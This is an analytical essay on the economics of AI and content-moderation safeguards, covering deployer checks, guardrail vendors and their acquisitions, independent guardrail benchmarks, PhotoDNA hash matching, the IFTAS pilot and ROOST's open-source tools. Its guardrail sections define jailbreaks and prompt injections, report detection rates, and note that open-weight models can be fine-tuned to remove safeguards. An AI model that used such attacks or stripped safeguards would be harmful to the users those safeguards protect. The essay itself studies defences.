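Human review has almost no economy of scale, since a doctor takes about twice as long to check 2,000 notes as 1,000. The cost of validation per user falls as one product grows, but it falls much less when another firm launches a different product. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents. Only five had built a formal set of test cases, and other deployments could not easily reuse them because the tasks were too specific. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to start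 from, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team could not standardise its tests even across its own clients, because each had its own tools and local ways of speaking.

Setting permissions is different because the software is expensive to write but easy to share, while choosing the settings may take a few hours. Responding to users falls in between. A deployer can buy the complaint system but still has to find out about mistakes. One team in the study, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learns of some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

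Economies of scale give the provider little advantage in work that has to be repeated for every customer, so it makes sense to leave that work to the firm that knows the setting best. Bank regulators took a similar view in 2011, when the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to manage the risks of every quantitative model they used, including those they bought. A small bank could do less checking than a large one, but it could not skip it. The essay *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* treats this guidance as a precedent for AI.

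### What large platforms give up

Social media companies apply one set of rules to many different settings, much as a model provider does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their moderation decisions and to send those reasons to a public database. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million decisions that eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, reported over four months from September 2023. Most were automated, and the platforms applied 99.13% of the decisions uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area.

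Platforms acted faster when detection was automated. Decisions that applied to a single country more often involved people and took longer. On TikTok, the median delay for decisions about France was more than 30 days. Papaevangelou and Votta conclude that pressure to act faster leads to more automation, which raises the risk of missing a post's context.

They could not measure how often that happens. The database doesn't record a post's language or link to the post, so nobody can use it to check whether a decision was right. Uniform treatment may also be correct, since a fraudulent advertisement is fraudulent in every country. The platforms supply the data themselves, and X reported that people made all its decisions even though its transparency reports mention automation. TikTok accounts for more than half of the total.

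The study is therefore good evidence that large platforms standardise, but weaker evidence that they make more mistakes as a result. A model provider with thousands of customers and a bank with ten million have the same reason as these platforms to standardise, so moving safeguards to the deployer preserves nuance only if the deployer serves a fairly narrow group or spends money on handling the differences among its customers.

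### Open-weight models and their users

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the provider. A deployer that rents a hosted model from a provider such as OpenAI is protected by the provider's classifiers and the model's safety training, but one that downloads a model gets only the safety training. The provider of a downloaded model can't watch for repeated misuse or close an abuser's account, because the requests never reach its servers.

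In the documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI warns businesses that they will sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protection of its hosted service. People can train the models further to remove their built-in safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add protections or withdraw access after release.

The job of protecting users then falls to whoever runs the model, either the deployer or a cloud company that hosts it. Narayanan and Kapoor would require every host of open or closed models to monitor and report misuse. Someone who misuses a model on a home computer has no host, so there may be no firm that can protect the people they target.

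Open-weight models are too capable to ignore. Bengio and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the task. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used them, to save money on large volumes of work or because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. A firm that can't send its data to a model provider may also be unable to send it to an outside classifier, in which case it has to run the classifier itself.

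Deployers can also take on more risk than they realise. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people can install on their own machines. Huawei's cloud division warns that the agent runs with the user's permissions unless someone isolates it, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole machine.

### What deployers have put in place

Many deployers rely on simple limits and human checks. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or on trial in 2025. Of the systems whose builders answered the relevant question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check the results. Some of the teams they interviewed let an agent read data but not change it, or gave it only the access rights of the employee using it. These teams put quality ahead of security and relied on these limits for much of their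 security.

These percentages are rough, since only 60 people answered the question about steps and only 31 answered the one about checking. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, so deployers may now let them run for longer.

Other surveys found less supervision. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, 36% said people at their organisation approved most AI actions beforehand. Another 26% said people reviewed selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people stepped in only after an alert, and 20% did not know how their organisation supervised AI. Deloitte found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide and records of what it did. However, Deloitte sells advice on such controls, and "mature"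 can be defined in different ways.

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, which can, for example, identify patients who are likely to get worse. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, most of these hospitals tested it for accuracy and bias and monitored it after installation. Fewer did so for all or most of their models.

*The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026) lists what deployers spend money on: approvals, testing, audit records, human review and documentation. Together these probably cost less than the AI itself. One analyst Slater-Robins interviewed said the biggest expense at many companies was adding controls to a system built without them.

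A survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, a messaging company, found that 74% of organisations using AI agents to communicate with customers have had to shut one down or reverse its launch. The figure was 81% among those with the most developed controls. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* attributes the higher figure to better-equipped firms noticing more failures. These firms may also run more agents, or riskier ones.

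### Duplication, expertise and small firms

Deployers seldom need to train a model to make a product safer, which weakens the objection that they will pay many times over for the same work. A reader of AI Snake Oil made an extreme version of that objection, arguing that if a general model is unsafe for every specific use, each application needs its own model at about $100 million. But 14 of the 20 teams in the study by Pan and colleagues used a model without modifying it and controlled it through instructions, permissions and review.

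Duplication is wasteful when every deployer needs the same check. Depending on each deployer's diligence is also dangerous when the risk is weapons that could kill large numbers of people. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* concedes that the model provider's controls have to be decisive against such weapons. The case for deployer-built safeguards is much stronger for checks that differ from one product to the next.

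The objection that deployers lack expertise is harder to answer. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that bought their models, and so perhaps knew less about them, were less likely to check whether they worked for their patients than well-funded hospitals that built their own.

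Safeguarding agents takes still more expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people miss many errors when they review only an agent's output, and that most deployers can't afford to test long tasks thoroughly. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps can follow nearly 10 million different paths. Tight permissions help with this too. An agent limited to three steps, with the same five actions at each, can follow only 125 paths, few enough to test them all. But it can also do less, and a competitor may be willing to allow more.

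A deployer may also be too small to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm with $200,000 in assets runs an application that has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so a safeguard that prevents it for $20,000 a year is worth having. But the firm can't lose more than its $200,000, so its own expected loss is only $2,000 a year. Even if the law makes it fully liable, it saves money by going without the safeguard.

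Software makes this mismatch common, because two people can run an application with a million users. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem if insurers could judge the risk. An insurer liable for the full $5 million would charge the firm at least $50,000 a year without the safeguard and far less with it, so the firm would save money by spending the $20,000 on the safeguard.

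## The case for buying safeguards from specialist vendors

If a deployer needs a check that its model provider doesn't supply, it can buy one from a vendor instead of building it. The vendor writes the software once and spreads the cost over all its customers, as the firm serving 400 deployers did in the earlier example. Where no vendor exists, firms repeat each other's work. Techdirt's *To Foster Competition In Social Media* describes two decades in which building moderation tools was "a bit like reinventing the wheel at every organization".

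A model provider can also spread the cost of safeguards across many customers, but its product has to suit nearly all of them. A specialist vendor can win customers by tailoring its safeguards to their needs. ZeroDrift, for example, sells a service that checks messages written by AI agents against each customer's own policies (Gillin, 2026, *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*).

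Vendors are also independent of the model provider, so they lose nothing by finding faults in its model, and their checks can keep working when a deployer switches models. They may see attacks on several providers' models. Bernard (2023), in *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, finds it credible that vendors combine what they learn from each client to serve all of them better.

Social media platforms have bought content moderation, which the industry calls trust and safety, from vendors for about twenty years, so their experience is a good test of these arguments.

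### From hired moderators to software suites

Platforms first turned to vendors for labour in the 2000s, when the largest companies could not keep up with the growing number of posts, countries and languages and outsourced much of the reviewing. Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025), drawing partly on interviews with people in the field, report in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* that the early vendors reviewed posts and labelled examples for training classifiers. Companies could hand over a type of content once they had clear rules for it, starting with spam and pornography. Facebook had not reached that stage in 2010, when about a dozen people there were still working from a one-page checklist of forbidden material, according to Just Security.

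In the mid-2010s, start-ups began to sell automated detection to companies other than the largest platforms, which already had it. The start-ups' founders had often worked at those platforms. Few of these firms lasted, and platforms or later vendors bought most of those that did.

The vendors that appeared from about 2018 sell suites of workflow tools. A suite typically lets one team write and change the rules, gives moderators a screen for reviewing posts, and shows managers how the work is going. Some suites include the vendor's own classifiers, and others let the platform plug in outside classifiers. Layoffs at the big platforms in 2022 and 2023 helped these vendors, because experienced staff moved to vendors and start-ups and the platforms had fewer engineers to build their own tools. The consultancy Duco counted 222 trust and safety vendors in early 2024. *Trust & Safety for Investors*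 (Bernard, 2024) notes that only about 62 of them were software companies with trust and safety as their main business.

### Why custom classifiers were a poor business

Shulruff and colleagues explain that the classifier start-ups struggled because custom classifiers were expensive to build and the customers had small budgets. Many customers wanted a classifier for their own rules and their own kind of content. A dating app and a children's game need different definitions of sexual content, for example, and a classifier trained on written posts is little use for live video.

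Economies of scale help a vendor only with the part of the product that customers share. Suppose a vendor spends $2 million a year on shared software and charges each customer $60,000 a year. If tailoring the product costs $20,000 per customer, each one contributes $40,000 towards the shared cost, and the vendor breaks even with 50 customers. If tailoring costs $80,000, because people have to label thousands of examples and relabel them when the rules change, each new customer adds $20,000 to the vendor's losses.

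Language models have made tailoring cheaper. A general model can read a policy written in plain language and apply it to a post, so changing a rule means editing a paragraph. If this cuts the cost of tailoring to $5,000, the vendor in the example breaks even with 37 customers. Advocates of this method argue that one model can handle the vast majority of cases without retraining, but the classifiers in the Bloomberg test still missed most of the risky questions after the team had added financial categories to the instructions.

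Cheap tailoring also helps customers do without a vendor, because a platform can paste its policy into a general model's prompt itself. This may be one reason the newer vendors put so much effort into the software around the classifier. Shulruff and colleagues describe them as trying to own the infrastructure that the older kinds of vendor depend on.

### Which platforms buy and which build

*Technology and Trust and Safety*, a 2024 study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 83% of large platforms preferred to build their own tools, while 58% of small digital companies worked with outside providers. Deloitte interviewed trust and safety leaders at 26 companies for the study.

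| Size of trust and safety team | Companies interviewed | Prefer to build their own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over 5,000 people) | 6 | 83% |
| Medium (200 to 5,000) | 6 | 66% |
| Small (under 200) | 14 | 42% |
| All | 26 | 58% |

The 83% is therefore five companies out of six, and one different answer would have made it 67%. The 58% of small companies is eight out of fourteen, of which four bought finished products and four developed tools with partners. Building was still the most common choice among small companies. The share of all 26 companies that preferred to build also happens to be 58%, so the figure is easy to misquote.

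DSIT warns that the sample doesn't represent the whole sector. Even the smallest team in the study had ten people, so the label "small" is misleading. Start-ups with no safety staff have the most to gain from buying safeguards, but the study didn't include any. DSIT also wanted the research to help British safety companies sell their products.

The pattern is still what one would expect from economies of scale. The large companies spent at least $100 million a year on trust and safety and could spread the cost of a tool over their own users. They also had reasons besides cost for building their own tools. Interviewees feared that a vendor might leak users' data or business secrets, and many said that products on the market needed a lot of adapting. Most companies that built tools still bought something from vendors, since only 12% of the companies used no technology vendors.

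### What the Digital Services Act did for vendors

Vendors expected the EU's Digital Services Act to bring them customers. In 2023 Bernard found several promising software that would make a platform compliant immediately. Two years later, founders of companies that sell workflow tools told Wright, one of Shulruff's co-authors, that the law had produced fewer new customers than many had expected.

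Many of the law's requirements concern process, such as explaining decisions and reporting on them, and don't specify how well a platform must detect harmful posts. Most small and mid-sized platforms therefore had little reason to replace their moderation software. They wanted to file the right documents on time, so they paid for independent consultants, policy advice and audits by accounting firms. The European Commission had not yet imposed a substantial fine when Shulruff and colleagues wrote in July 2025, and demand may grow as enforcement increases.

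Some vendors adapted by selling software that writes transparency reports. The French company Tremau had offered advice alongside its software from early on, and by 2023 it was advising three of the 17 platforms that the Commission had designated as very large.

This evidence comes from interviews with founders, not sales figures, but it suggests that a legal duty to have safeguards doesn't necessarily create a market for good ones. Firms will spend their money on documents if that is what the regulator checks. Vendors might have sold more software if the law had set a standard for detection.

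### Who sells AI guardrails

Vendors of AI safeguards usually call their products guardrails or firewalls. Most of these products are classifiers that block harmful content, leaks of private data, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, like the one in the referral letter.

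Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a small online directory, listed 17 products in November 2026, five of which had an open-source version. The sellers include the cloud providers, the network companies Akamai and Cloudflare, and F5, a security company that got its guardrails by buying the start-up CalypsoAI.

Many other start-ups have also been bought. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases in the 18 months to autumn 2025. The prices, some of them estimates, total more than $2.5 billion.

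| Start-up | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million |
| Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million |

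Forrester thinks the buyers wanted expert staff and a product to sell quickly, and that each feared being the only large security company without one. The start-ups had customers with tight budgets and had to deal with rules that differed from country to country.

The buying continued in 2026. Akamai agreed to buy LayerX, which controls how employees use AI in their browsers, for about $205 million (Palmer, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026). In August, the software company Anaconda bought the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In September, the security company Upwind bought Aegis, a nine-month-old start-up (Globes, *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis*, 2026). Investors are still funding new entrants such as AIR Security, which appeared in September with $50 million and a firewall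 that inspects the plugins and other add-ons that agents use (Townsend, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, 2026).

Security companies buy guardrail start-ups to sell their guardrails to the security companies' own customers. A deployer may therefore get guardrails as part of a security package it already pays for. That makes them easier to adopt, but the deployer is less likely to compare them with alternatives.

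Model providers do more damage to the case for vendors when they buy them, because the vendors lose their independence. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data leaks. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used the software. The start-up was reportedly worth $86 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, so this was a small purchase for OpenAI. A company choosing between OpenAI's models and a rival's may now be testing both with software that OpenAI owns. OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source version, which lets outsiders inspect the tests, but it will decide which tests its staff write next.

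In October, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's purchase of Opaque Systems. This purchase raises less of a conflict because Opaque's technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it, and does not evaluate the model.

### What independent tests found

Guardrail products did poorly in early independent tests. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of them with six general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Every model scored higher overall than every product. One product, LLM Guard, caught none of the directly harmful questions in nine of eleven categories and about 3% in the other two. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make its judgements, so a guardrail from an outside firm can still depend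 on a model provider.

A larger test has since produced results more favourable to specialised safeguards. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and included speed and cost. The best specialised classifiers now detect about as many openly harmful requests and answers as the best general models, and specialised classifiers are typically about five times as fast. General models are still better at recognising jailbreaks without too many false alarms, but two specialised detectors ranked first on prompt injections.

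The most accurate classifier for harmful requests was Qwen3Guard, which anyone can download. It caught 94.9% of them, flagged none of the harmless ones, and cost less than a cent per 1,000 prompts when run in batches. The two general models that did about as well are also open-weight. A vendor can hardly charge much for basic detection when free models do it this well, so it has to charge for other things, such as tailoring, updates and support. Bernard warned investors in 2024 that advances in AI could make vendors' products cheaper and harder to tell apart.

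Vendors' own figures are a poor guide to how well their products work. Lakera claimed to detect over 98% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, according to CyberScoop. Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard on its default settings and found that it caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests. Those requests were unusual, because the researchers had wrapped them in jailbreak language, and some deployers would be happy to block them. On prompt injections, Lakera Guard had a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, while the free detector PIGuard caught slightly fewer attacks but had a false-alarm rate of only 0.3%.

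Waibl and colleagues conclude that a buyer has "no reliable basis for comparison". Their own test doesn't cover real traffic or agents, even though many of the newest vendors offer to protect agents. One of the few other public rankings comes from a guardrail vendor, whose products top most of the categories.

A deployer can't easily find out for itself either. Users complain about false alarms, but the deployer may never learn of a harmful answer that the guardrail missed. This uncertainty can drive good products off the market. Suppose half the guardrails are worth $15,000 a year to a deployer and the other half only $3,000. A deployer that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $9,000. If a good guardrail costs $10,000 a year to supply, its maker will stop selling it, even though it is worth $5,000 more to each deployer than it costs to supply.

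Independent testing would solve much of this problem, but published results are a public good, so each buyer can wait for others to fund the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported BELLS-O with a grant.

### When a vendor disappears

Twitter bought Smyte, one of the classifier start-ups, in 2018. Smyte had sold protection against abuse and fraud to Quora, GoFundMe and other sites, and many of them lost the service almost immediately after the sale. 9to5Mac reported that some had multi-year contracts. Twitter admitted it could have given better notice, according to The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*.

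Smyte's customers lost a detection service, which another supplier could replace. Switching is harder when a platform handles appeals, moderators' work and reports to regulators in one vendor's software. Shulruff and colleagues warn that the difficulty of leaving could let a few vendors shape how the whole industry works. A simple AI guardrail is closer to Smyte's product, since a deployer can keep a downloadable classifier ready as a substitute, at least for harms that are much the same everywhere. Rules and settings that a vendor has built up around one deployer's business would take longer to replace.

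### The vendors' interest in regulation

Shulruff and colleagues point out that vendors gain when the law requires platforms to do more. Bernard reports that sceptics saw all or part of the UK's Online Safety Act as a way to send business to the country's safety technology companies. The Act obliges platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful content, and the British government has supported these companies with a challenge fund and an innovation network.

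Vendors' interest in a rule is a reason to discount their estimates of how much safety software platforms need, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. The Digital Services Act shows that vendors can be wrong about which rules will benefit them.

### The people who do the reviewing

Outsourced labour is still a large part of the business. In 2023 one attendee at a trust and safety conference estimated that outsourcing firms employed about 100,000 first-level moderators. A senior executive at TaskUs, one of these firms, told Bernard that clients had moved more of the work offshore to save money.

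Some of the saving may come at the expense of moderators. Reviewing violent or abusive material can damage their health, and the hourly rate that a platform pays may not compensate them for that damage. An outsourcing firm that spends more on counselling or gives longer breaks has to charge more than its rivals or earn less. Even milder content can do harm. TaskUs' *How to protect moderators from the effects of less severe content* describes research by the company's own staff, who found that vague policies and fragmented work add to the strain.

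Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called outsourcing content moderation "an outsourcing of responsibility" in a 2020 report. Axios' *A call to end outsourced content moderation for social media platforms* lists his recommendations, which include employing moderators directly, doubling their number and giving them better medical and mental health care. Direct employment would make it harder for a platform to ignore the cost of sick or exhausted staff. The platform would also lose the savings that led it to outsource. According to DSIT, content moderation is still the work platforms most often outsource.

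Bad publicity has had some effect. After reports about its moderators' traumatic experiences, the outsourcing firm Teleperformance said in 2022 that it would stop moderating content. It later reversed the decision and promised to do more for its moderators' health.

Automation reduces the number of posts people have to see, but classifiers need people to label examples. Outsourcing firms told Bernard that labelling data for machine learning was a growing share of their business. In *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026), PwC expects automation to take over routine decisions and leave people with the complex and serious ones. The remaining moderators could then spend more of each day on the worst material.

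## The case for shared tools with common funding

A vendor has to recover its development costs from its customers, and the resulting price keeps some deployers out even when serving them would cost very little. In the earlier example, a shared classifier cost $1 million a year plus $5,000 for each deployer connected, so 400 deployers paid $7,500 each. Suppose another 100 deployers would each save only $6,000 a year by using it. Even with 500 customers, the price would have to be $7,000 to cover costs, so the 100 stay out. If a donor, a group of large firms or a government pays the $1 million, the price can fall to $5,000 and all 500 join. Each newcomer gains $1,000 a year, and outsiders suffer less harm.

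Content moderation has had tools of this kind since 2009, starting with ones that detect photographs of child sexual abuse. Platforms disagree about what counts as hate speech or nudity, but they all have to remove these photographs, so they can share one tool without first agreeing on a policy.

### PhotoDNA and shared lists of known images

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal files. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so abusers could avoid detection by resizing a picture. In 2009 Microsoft and Dartmouth College began developing PhotoDNA, which gives similar pictures similar hashes. Microsoft explains that the software turns a picture grey, divides it into a grid and assigns a number to each square.

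Paine and Graham-Cumming, in *Announcing the CSAM Scanning Tool, Free for All Cloudflare Customers*, demonstrate this kind of matching on a photograph of dogs. They changed the colours and added a border and random noise. The altered photograph's hash was 4,913 units from the original's, on a scale that runs to about 5 million. The hashes of two unrelated photographs were 713,061 units apart. Whoever runs the check chooses the distance below which two pictures count as a match. A larger distance catches more altered copies but raises more false alarms.

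Microsoft led the development of PhotoDNA, used it on its own services and in late 2009 donated it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse images. NCMEC supplies the list of hashes, drawn from the worst images that online companies report to it. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2011 and Twitter in 2014. By 2015 more than 70 companies and organisations were using it.

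Smaller firms had more trouble using PhotoDNA because they had to install it on their own servers and keep it up to date, which Microsoft acknowledged took time, money and expertise. In 2015 Microsoft launched a free version that runs in its cloud. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, a third party vets every applicant, and customers must let Microsoft monitor how they use the service. Because access is restricted, PhotoDNA is a club good, even though it is free to join.

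Besides money, there is a security reason to restrict access to image-matching software. Anyone with unrestricted access could keep altering a picture until it no longer matched, which is why, according to Paine and Graham-Cumming, the details of such software remain secret. But they also complained in 2019 that start-ups could not get the tools they needed to grow: "You have to get big to get into the club".

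Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds these images and gets websites to remove them, also began with a club, whose members can use its list of hashes under licence. IWF's *Teens face 'crisis' of online sexual exploitation* (2025) puts the list at 2,883,015 hashes. In April 2025 the IWF launched Image Intercept, a free checking service for small platforms, with money from the Home Office.

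By the end of 2025 the service had compared 12.6 million files with the list and confirmed 16,339 matches, according to IWF's *Image Intercept*. That is about 130 matches per 100,000 files. The rate is not typical of small platforms, because the service also accepts high-risk sites that do not fit the charity's membership model. The authorities had suspended one user, the image host Zupimages, more than once over such material. Still, the figures suggest that the membership model had left out some of the sites where checks find the most matches.

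Similarly, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Meta, Google, Microsoft and others founded in 2017, began as a shared database of hashes of terrorist material.

### A pilot for Mastodon servers

Mastodon is a social network made up of separate servers, many run by volunteers, whose users can follow one another. It is part of a wider group of connected services called the fediverse. In *Securing Federated Platforms*, Roth and Lai (2024) compared the moderation tools of such networks with those of large platforms and interviewed 32 developers, moderators and researchers. They found the networks had weaker tools and no sustainable way to pay for safety work.

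Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a non-profit that supports the volunteers, tried to fill one of the gaps. Its 26-week pilot covered eight services with about 450,000 accounts in total, 30,000 of them active in a given month. Each service sent its posts to IFTAS, which discarded those without pictures or videos and checked the rest against several lists of hashes. A person reviewed every match. IFTAS then reported illegal files to NCMEC, told the server's operator and kept the evidence the law requires.

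According to IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem*, the pilot received 3.9 million posts containing 1.86 million media files. IFTAS filed 53 reports covering 80 of those files, or about 4.3 per 100,000. The true number was higher, because reviewers did not report matches they lacked the expertise to judge. Some users had apparently opened accounts to advertise such material before moving to an encrypted service to sell it.

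IFTAS used many lists in its pilot to see which worked. Those kept by child-protection charities were far more effective than those from commercial suppliers, which also produced most of the false alarms. The pilot had only a handful of false alarms, so it is better evidence of which lists to prefer than of how much better they are. The charities' advantage is plausible, since they receive reports from the public, companies and the police.

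The money ran out soon afterwards. IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* puts the cost of the technology alone at more than $60,000 a year. If that covered only a service the size of the pilot, it came to 13 cents per account, or $2 per active user. IFTAS approached dozens of foundations and hundreds of companies and other organisations. In 2024 this brought in just under $10,000, mostly from a crowdfunding campaign, with recurring donations of about $400 a month, which would have covered 8% of the cost of the technology.

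Reviewing matches and complying with the law cost much more. IFTAS budgeted $1.2 million for all its work in 2025–26, a large part of it for legal advice and content review. It had applied for two grants worth $300,000, but both required matching funds that it did not have. Funders told its director that the work was vital but "not aligned with our current funding goals". In March 2025 IFTAS (2025) announced that it was ending the scanning service.

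This looks like underprovision partly because most of the benefit went to people who were never likely to pay, including the children in the pictures, whom every new copy harms again, and the operators of other servers. Mastodon servers keep local copies of media from other servers, so a file that goes undetected on one can end up on many. Applying the pilot's rate to the network's 1.6 billion posts, IFTAS estimated that tens of thousands of known illegal files were in circulation. That may be too low, because the eight services had volunteered for checks and criminals probably prefer servers that do not.

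The closure shows that nobody paid for the service, but it was underprovided only if it was also worth its cost. At the pilot's rate it would have found about 160 reportable files a year, so the technology alone cost at least $375 per file. Many people would think that cheap, but a foundation could reasonably argue that the same money might remove more images elsewhere, and that eight servers were too few to share the fixed cost of lawyers and trained reviewers. Server operators also had another way to get the scanning.

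### Free scanning from Cloudflare

When IFTAS closed the service, it told operators to ask the companies that host or deliver their sites to do the checking, and suggested Cloudflare. Cloudflare stores copies of its customers' web pages and pictures around the world so that they load faster. Since December 2019, customers have been able to switch on a free tool that hashes pictures as Cloudflare stores them and checks them against lists of known abuse images. The tool blocks any match and notifies the customer.

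Cloudflare bundles the tool with its other services, though it neither wrote Mastodon nor runs the server. It already handles the files, and it had more than 2 million customers when it introduced the tool, so it could spread the development cost widely.

Many sites did not use Cloudflare's CSAM tool even though it was free. Customers first had to obtain their own reporting credentials from NCMEC, which many small sites found too confusing or too much work. INHOPE's *Cloudflare Simplifying the Fight Against CSAM* notes that this requirement had inadvertently limited the tool to American companies. Cloudflare dropped it in February 2025, and according to the company's *Fight CSAM More Easily Than Ever* (2025), customers now need only a verified email address. Truong, in *A simpler path to a safer Internet*, reports that monthly adoption rose by 1,600%, to 17 times the earlier rate. The percentage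 does not show how many sites use the tool, but it suggests that paperwork had kept out most of the sites willing to use it.

Cloudflare's tool replaces only part of what IFTAS did, and only for servers that use Cloudflare. Site owners still have to file their own reports, and nobody at IFTAS reviews the matches first. The tool therefore saves a volunteer the $60,000 technology cost, but not the reviewing and reporting that took up much of the larger budget.

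Image Intercept could help such servers, but in July 2025 IFTAS was still asking whether the tool would work with Mastodon, how much effort it would take and whether volunteers would qualify (*IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM*, 2025).

### ROOST and its open-source tools

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a much richer non-profit than IFTAS, launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, a month before IFTAS closed its scanning service. *Launching ROOST*, by its president, François, puts its initial funding at $28 million, while Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) puts it at more than $27 million. The founding partners were Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, the Knight and McGovern foundations, AI Collaborative, Project Liberty Institute and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

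The sum would have covered IFTAS's planned budget for more than 20 years. It is less than a third of what each large company in the British government's study spends on trust and safety in a year.

François says the foundations are addressing a "market failure around safety technology". Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, told Platformer that safety engineers often have to start from scratch when they change jobs because there are no reliable open-source parts to build on. ROOST therefore publishes open-source software. It does not write content rules, so each platform still decides what to remove.

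| | What it does | Origin | Users include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Applies a platform's rules to events such as sign-ups and posts, and helps staff investigate patterns | Donated by Discord | Bluesky, Discord, Matrix |
| Coop | Sends flagged posts to reviewers, records decisions, handles appeals and files reports with NCMEC | Acquired from Cove | Bluesky, Kyodo |
| Model community | Collects open safety models and advice on using them | OpenAI, Roblox, Mistral and others | Anyone who downloads a model |

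According to ROOST, Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. Coop reached its first full release in June 2026. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* mentions an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users that expects to cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95% by running Coop itself. Spending on "safety tools" would not normally include paying the people who review posts, and an organisation that size can also afford engineers to run the software. Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, is more like the firms ROOST wants to help, and ROOST reports that Coop caught threats there that had previously gone undetected.

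Some platforms still need a vendor even when the code is open. Musubi, for example, runs Coop as a hosted service for platforms that do not want to operate it themselves. Because the code is open, a rival could offer the same service, so if Musubi ended its service, its customers would have a better chance of keeping their tools than Smyte's did.

By late 2026 ROOST had begun testing software as well as publishing it. On 10 November it announced an independent study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurately different products detect child sexual abuse material, along with a guide to help platforms run their own evaluations. Buyers of guardrails have had little evidence of this kind.

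Large gaps remain. In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) acknowledged that platforms lacked some of the open-source parts they most urgently needed, especially for child safety, because those parts did not exist. Coop has since filled one of these gaps, but in June 2026 it and Osprey still worked separately. According to ROOST's project roadmap, some advanced features depend on "sustained resourcing and team growth".

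ROOST also does not run its tools for anyone. Blaede (2026), who works at ROOST, recognises in *T&S Across the Fediverse* that a server for one family is exposed to everyone on the network but has no safety team. Few people running such a server would operate Coop and Osprey themselves. At a fediverse conference, Blaede asked a group of about thirty people who was familiar with trust and safety, and two raised their hands. Blaede suggests that trusted organisations could run the tools for many servers, which is close to what IFTAS did.

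### A classifier that reads the user's policy

In October 2025, OpenAI worked with ROOST to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying content. They apply a policy written in plain language, so the rules can change without retraining the models.

The user gives gpt-oss-safeguard a policy and the content to check against it. The model works through how the policy applies, then gives its decision and reasoning. A gaming forum might write a policy against posts that sell cheats, find that the model also flags players complaining about cheats, and add a sentence to exempt them. The change takes effect immediately. OpenAI had already built an internal tool on the same principle and trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

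Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better than gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, on one of OpenAI's own tests, which required classifying each item correctly under several policies at once. But OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than either version.

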